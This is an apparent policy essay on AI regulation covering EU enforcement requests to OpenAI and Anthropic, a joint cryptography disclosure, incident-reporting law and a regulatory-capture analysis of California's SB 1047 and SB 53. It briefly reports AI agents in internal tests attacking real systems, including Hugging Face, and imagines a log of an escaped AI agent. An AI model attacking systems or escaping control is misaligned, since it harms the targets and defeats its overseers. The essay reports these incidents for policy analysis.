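OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

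Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own".

The companies' best defence is probably that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exclusion covers both companies' incidents because they happened during internal tests. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during research.

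The answer may differ between the two models OpenAI named in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model that it later described as a prototype never intended for release. The exemption fits the prototype well, but it fits GPT-5.6 Sol badly if that model was already on sale in Europe, because a provider must keep assessing the risks of a model it sells.

The Act's exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as deliberately trying out a system outside the laboratory. Nobody planned such a trial when the agents attacked real systems, so the Commission would have to argue that the term also covers a test that reaches real systems by accident. If the Commission loses, developers could run their most dangerous tests on unreleased models with little supervision under the Act, and legislators would have to change the law.

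### Telling the US government first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

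Withholding the methods was reasonable because, although engineers can often fix a flawed program within days, replacing an algorithm used across the internet takes years, and attackers would use that time. The companies did give the public something to act on by moving up their own switch to the newer standards, which they now plan for the first half of 2027.

The order in which the companies told people is harder to defend. The US government has spies who want to read other countries' messages as well as experts who protect American ones. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the United States and confirmed that it was new and valid, but the public does not know which other governments got a warning. Because the companies did not name the algorithms, people had to guess which systems were at risk, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply.

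Each company could help outsiders hold it to account later by publishing a digital fingerprint of its full findings. This short code reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone edits the document. When the findings come out, anyone could check that they are the same ones the company had in December 2026.

### Candour and liability

A lawyer at another developer could conclude from California's lawsuit that disclosure is risky, because OpenAI told the state about more than 80 incidents and the complaint now cites that number. But the complaint also cites the company's thin answers to the subpoenas, so saying little did not protect it either. Counsel can honestly advise a client to report everything the law requires and volunteer nothing else. When the legal definition of an incident excludes an attack by hundreds of AI agents, a client who follows that advice leaves the government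 badly informed.

A broader definition would therefore help most. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The Hugging Face attack might well have qualified. OpenAI, which opposed that bill and SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, has since become Anthropic's policy chief.

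Companies would report incidents more willingly if the report itself could not be used against them. A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure takes this approach. Once its reporting rules apply, nobody will be able to use a company's report as evidence in court, but the underlying logs and emails will still be available. This is a fair compromise because people harmed by an incident lose no evidence they would have had if the company had stayed silent. A safe harbour that also excused the reported conduct would be much worse, since a developer could run reckless tests and escape liability by reporting them afterwards.

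Aviation has a more lenient reporting system. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. Removing names works less well in AI because officials could often guess which of five frontier developers had sent a report.

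Confidentiality also limits what the public can learn. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and the state's yearly summaries will leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. The state could still publish how many incidents each company reported, how serious they were and how quickly the reports arrived. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the expert report that inspired SB 53 went further and suggested a public incident registry like those in aviation and medicine.

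A regulator also needs a way to discover incidents that a company hides. California has no systematic way to check compliance with SB 53 and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation. But the law's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who found the log of an escaped AI agent would have to rely on more general employment laws. Extending the protections to everyone who works for a developer, including contractors, would place almost no burden on an honest company.

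## Telling useful expertise from regulatory capture

Developers provide information that regulators need and ask for rules that suit the developers, often in the same letter. Whether the result is regulatory capture, as critics say, or consultation, as the companies say, depends on the evidence and on how capture is defined.

### Competing definitions

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a government can do things for them that they cannot do alone, such as keeping out new competitors. One of his examples was the American board that licensed airlines, which had not let in a new major carrier since 1938. An AI version would be a licence that only companies like Google and OpenAI could afford.

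*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a strict definition of capture that also covers rules that are too weak. A policy outcome counts as capture only if it is against the public interest and resulted from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad laws that no company wanted and good laws that companies lobbied for.

Other definitions are broader. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whose definition includes any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Some researchers count the methods companies use to seek influence as capture, whether or not any rule changed.

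Suppose a senator plans to require the test on forty simulated networks, and a developer persuades her to drop it. This is capture on a broad definition, but on the strict one we first need to know whether the test would have made anyone safer. If the simulated networks were so unrealistic that the results meant nothing, she was right to drop the requirement.

The strict definition is better for judging a particular rule, because under a broad one even an engineer correcting a mistake counts as capture. But applying the strict definition requires saying what the public interest is, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. The broad definitions work better as an early warning, since proof of harm may not come until after an accident.

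Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to cause it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rules still do some good but less than they should.

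### What the studies of AI policy found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. They asked how AI companies influence US policy.

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Presenting regulation as a way to lose an "AI arms race" with China |
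| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Agenda-setting can be hard to notice because it may look like help. One former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies about technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A developer could spend months discussing how many attempts a model should get at each of the forty networks, until nobody was asking whether the model should be sold.

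Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about the kind of capture that Stigler described. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and one of those thought developers were not yet trying to do this because they had not turned their models into successful businesses. Developers have since done so, and the danger of rules that shut out small rivals therefore deserves more attention than it got in 2024.

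The numbers in the table are rough. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and they left out anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They also showed each expert a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some of the answers. Still, the experts did not agree to everything on the list, and only one mentioned information overload, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. This fits Tran and colleagues' finding that businesses cite less evidence in public comments than most other groups do.

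Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead of interviews. They listed 27 patterns of corporate influence, such as lobbying, retaliation and "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 articles. They drew 25 of these at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 came from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. To choose them, the team started with 24,629 search results, kept only Reuters articles because of the agency's reputation for reliability, and filtered those by title before sampling.

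Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, some of the same patterns for 44 and none of the same patterns for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. This left 249 instances, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters ones.

The most common patterns involved shaping public debate or getting around existing law. The researchers judged that companies disregarded laws in 17% of the articles and misinterpreted them in 14%. About half the articles contained an argument justifying the companies' behaviour. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation (16%), followed by complaints about red tape (15%).

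The figure of 249 is easy to misread because the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* presents all 100 articles as coverage of the four events, although a quarter came from the researchers' forum. This matters because lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Companies were lobbying hard during those negotiations, so the 3% probably reflects what Reuters chose to cover. Such counts can show which methods reporters notice, but they are a poor guide to how often companies use them.

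The patterns are also so broad that the researchers found at least one in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles. The list includes breaking copyright law, which does not in itself influence any rule. It also includes "playing victim", or complaining in public about unfair rules, which a company may do with good reason. News reports seldom reveal what a rule would have said without lobbying. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results do not show whether any of these methods changed a regulation, so their list is most useful for deciding where to investigate.

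*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes the more specific accusation that companies can use safety work itself to avoid binding rules. Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, which supports leaving that decision to them. But they also describe the science of testing as "nascent", which supports delaying legislation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in 2024 that the immaturity of the science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had urged the government to help the science mature. Publicly funded institutes and academics then work on the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more trustworthy.

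Yew and Judge make a similar point about open models. Google asked EU lawmakers to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, citing its importance to innovation, and the final Act exempts much of it. The exemption gives companies a reason to call a model "open" even when they publish little about how they made it.

Yew and Judge do not claim that safety work fails to protect people. The two statements about testing can both be true, because a test may be good enough to justify caution but still too crude to put in a statute. The argument that the science is too immature for a law becomes suspicious when a company never says what result would make it mature enough. Legislators could ask for that in writing, along with a date for revisiting the question. By 2026, Amodei was asking for a government agency that could block releases.

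### The case for company influence

Regulators often know too little to write good rules alone. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. For frontier models, much of that data exists only inside the companies. A rule written without it could require a test that no laboratory can run, or fail to cover the ability that matters most.

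Legislators have also used company practice as a workable starting point. The safety frameworks that California and the EU now require began as documents developers wrote for themselves. Some companies have supported laws that bind them, as Anthropic did with California's SB 53.

The companies also disagree with one another about preemption, audits and the power to block a release, and they have paid for opposing election campaigns. A legislator who hears from both Anthropic and Meta will learn the weak points of each company's plan. Accusations of capture can serve private interests too, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some, particularly those from companies that would benefit from being believed.

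These are good reasons to let companies speak, but they do not show that officials give companies' views the right weight. Early studies of US rulemaking found little evidence that businesses had more influence than anyone else. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, which Tran and colleagues also review, found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Officials want data and companies can afford to supply it, so a company's letter may both improve a rule and tilt it in the company's favor. Disagreement among companies also helps less on subjects where they share an interest; few developers, for example, will argue for higher fines on developers.

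### Four questions about a rule change

An outsider can learn a good deal by asking four questions:

1. What did the rule say before?
2. What did the company ask for?
3. What changed?
4. Who gained or lost safety?

The first three questions test whether the change matches the request. A match doesn't prove influence. Officials may have had their own reasons, so it helps to check what reasons they gave and who else wanted the same change. The fourth question separates capture from useful advice. If a change saves a company money and leaves everyone as safe as before, the company has improved the rule.

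Much of the evidence that people cite about influence doesn't help answer these questions. The number of industry members on JTC 21, a company's lobbying total and a list of who met the drafters of the EU code show only an opportunity for influence. Testing whether a company influenced the text requires two dated versions of it and a document stating what the company asked for.

### California's path from SB 1047 to SB 53

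California is a good place to try the test because its legislature publishes each version of a bill, along with analyses by committee staff. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and undergo outside audits. According to the California Assembly, it would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

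An early version of the bill created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would issue guidance and review developers' yearly certifications. In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, above all by replacing "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Companies would choose their own precautions, and the state would hold them responsible if a catastrophe followed. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that legislators removed the division in August and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm. They moved some powers to another agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors, so Anthropic did not get everything it wanted.

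The change closely matches the request. It is harder to say whether it made anyone less safe. Under the amended bill, the state would have had less power to stop a careless developer before harm occurred, and a fine does little for people who have already died. But a new office writing detailed rules in 2024 might have required the wrong precautions, and the amended bill still gave companies a reason to take care. This looks like a case of strong influence and, at most, weak capture.

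Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had strongly opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Newsom's explanation did not mention any company's request (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which also puts its main duties on developers of the largest models, and only those with revenue above $500 million. His objection to covering only the largest models therefore does not explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other.

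Newsom had another reason for vetoing SB 1047, which was that rules should rest on evidence. He appointed experts after the veto, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Opposition to SB 1047 also came from outside the industry, including from members of Congress, who wrote in a letter that the bill still had "substantial problems" after the August amendments (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The veto gave OpenAI what it wanted, but nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI's opposition was decisive.

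The history of SB 53 is clearer. In July 2025 an Assembly committee strengthened the bill, partly by adding independent audits. By September, legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", in the words of the California Assembly's analysis. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
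| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Reportable loss of control | Causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Causes death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 |

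The last change made the bill stricter, so the opponents did not win on every point. Raising the revenue threshold mainly helped medium-sized developers, while Google and OpenAI remained covered. Sparing the smaller competitors is the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts.

The new definition of an incident probably did the most damage. Because of it, OpenAI did not have to tell California about the attack on Hugging Face. The July 2025 wording probably would have required a report, since a break-in of that kind plausibly damages property. Missing such an incident is worse for the state than having to sort through the many trivial reports a broader definition would bring, because officials cannot learn from incidents they never hear about.

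Dropping the audits was also a loss for the public. Illinois has since passed a law that requires them from 2028, two years earlier than California's bill would have, which suggests that the idea was practical. Lowering the fine matters less for the richest companies, but a $10 million fine would have been 2% of yearly revenue for a developer just above the new threshold.

The evidence is weakest on the second question. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The analysis does not show which of them asked for which change, or which member companies pushed for it. The September analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter and the July summary does not, but this does not show whether Anthropic wanted the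 cuts or merely accepted them.

The verdict also depends on the baseline. The public got less protection than the July draft offered, but more than it had after the veto, when California had no such law. A stronger bill might have been vetoed too. This fits Carpenter and Moss's description of weak capture. The evidence is fairly good for the changes to the definition of an incident and to the audits, but meeting their full standard would require showing who asked for those changes and why.

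### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Published meeting records would not have filled that gap, because they usually show who met but seldom what anyone requested. They do reveal imbalances. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues noted that industry had 77% of the registered meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023. But another thought that disclosing meetings with legislators would help only slightly, and most of those interviewed doubted that transparency alone could curb industry influence.

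Publishing the text seems to work better. Critics of the EU code could compare its drafts and protest when discrimination became an optional risk, and the final version restored part of what they had lost. Anthropic promised to revise its federal bill after Politico published it. California could go further and publish the name of whoever asked for each amendment. The European Parliament already requires its lead negotiators to list the organisations that gave them input, though not what each one wanted.

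Public funding for civil society gives officials evidence they would otherwise not get. Tran and colleagues found that civil society groups cite more than twice as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length. The best evidence on whether such funding changes rules comes from the electricity industry. Many American states fund an advocate who represents consumers when electricity companies ask to raise prices. In a 2014 study, Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators allowed the companies lower profits in states that had such an advocate. States that care more about consumers may also be more likely to create the post, so the advocate may not explain all of the difference. Still, this evidence is stronger than any for similar funding in AI.

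Research on people who move between government and industry gives mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show future employers how good they were. An official who hopes to work for a developer may therefore have reasons to be either lenient or tough.

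Restrictions on such moves also have drawbacks. In 2011 Marc Law and Cheryl Long compared American states with and without limits on the later jobs of electricity regulators. In states with limits, fewer regulators went into industry, but regulators had less expertise and stayed in office for less time. A loss of expertise would be a serious problem in AI, where governments already struggle to hire. Such limits can also miss important cases. A rule for departing officials might not have covered Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the study behind SB 53 as an outside expert and later joined Anthropic. A ban on handling matters that involve a likely future employer, with a cooling-off period of perhaps a year for senior regulators, would drive away fewer experts than a long general ban on industry jobs.

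Birhane and colleagues also draw on the campaign against tobacco companies, where one scholar recommended binding rules to keep government and industry apart. Strict separation makes sense when officials need little from an industry beyond compliance. AI regulators, however, need access to the models and the people who built them, so they would have to adopt the rules on conflicts of interest without most of the separation.

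The most direct evidence from AI supports having experts inside government, although that evidence comes from individual cases. US government testers found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and European Commission officials knew enough to reject ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. In both cases, public employees could judge a company's work without relying on the company's own assessment.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical knowledge are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This is good if those rules would have failed, but worrying if the experts have absorbed the industry's assumptions. It therefore matters who pays the experts. Outside money, some of it from technology companies, already supports technical staff in Washington. Paying them from a public budget would cost taxpayers more, but they could then contradict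 a developer without risking their funding.
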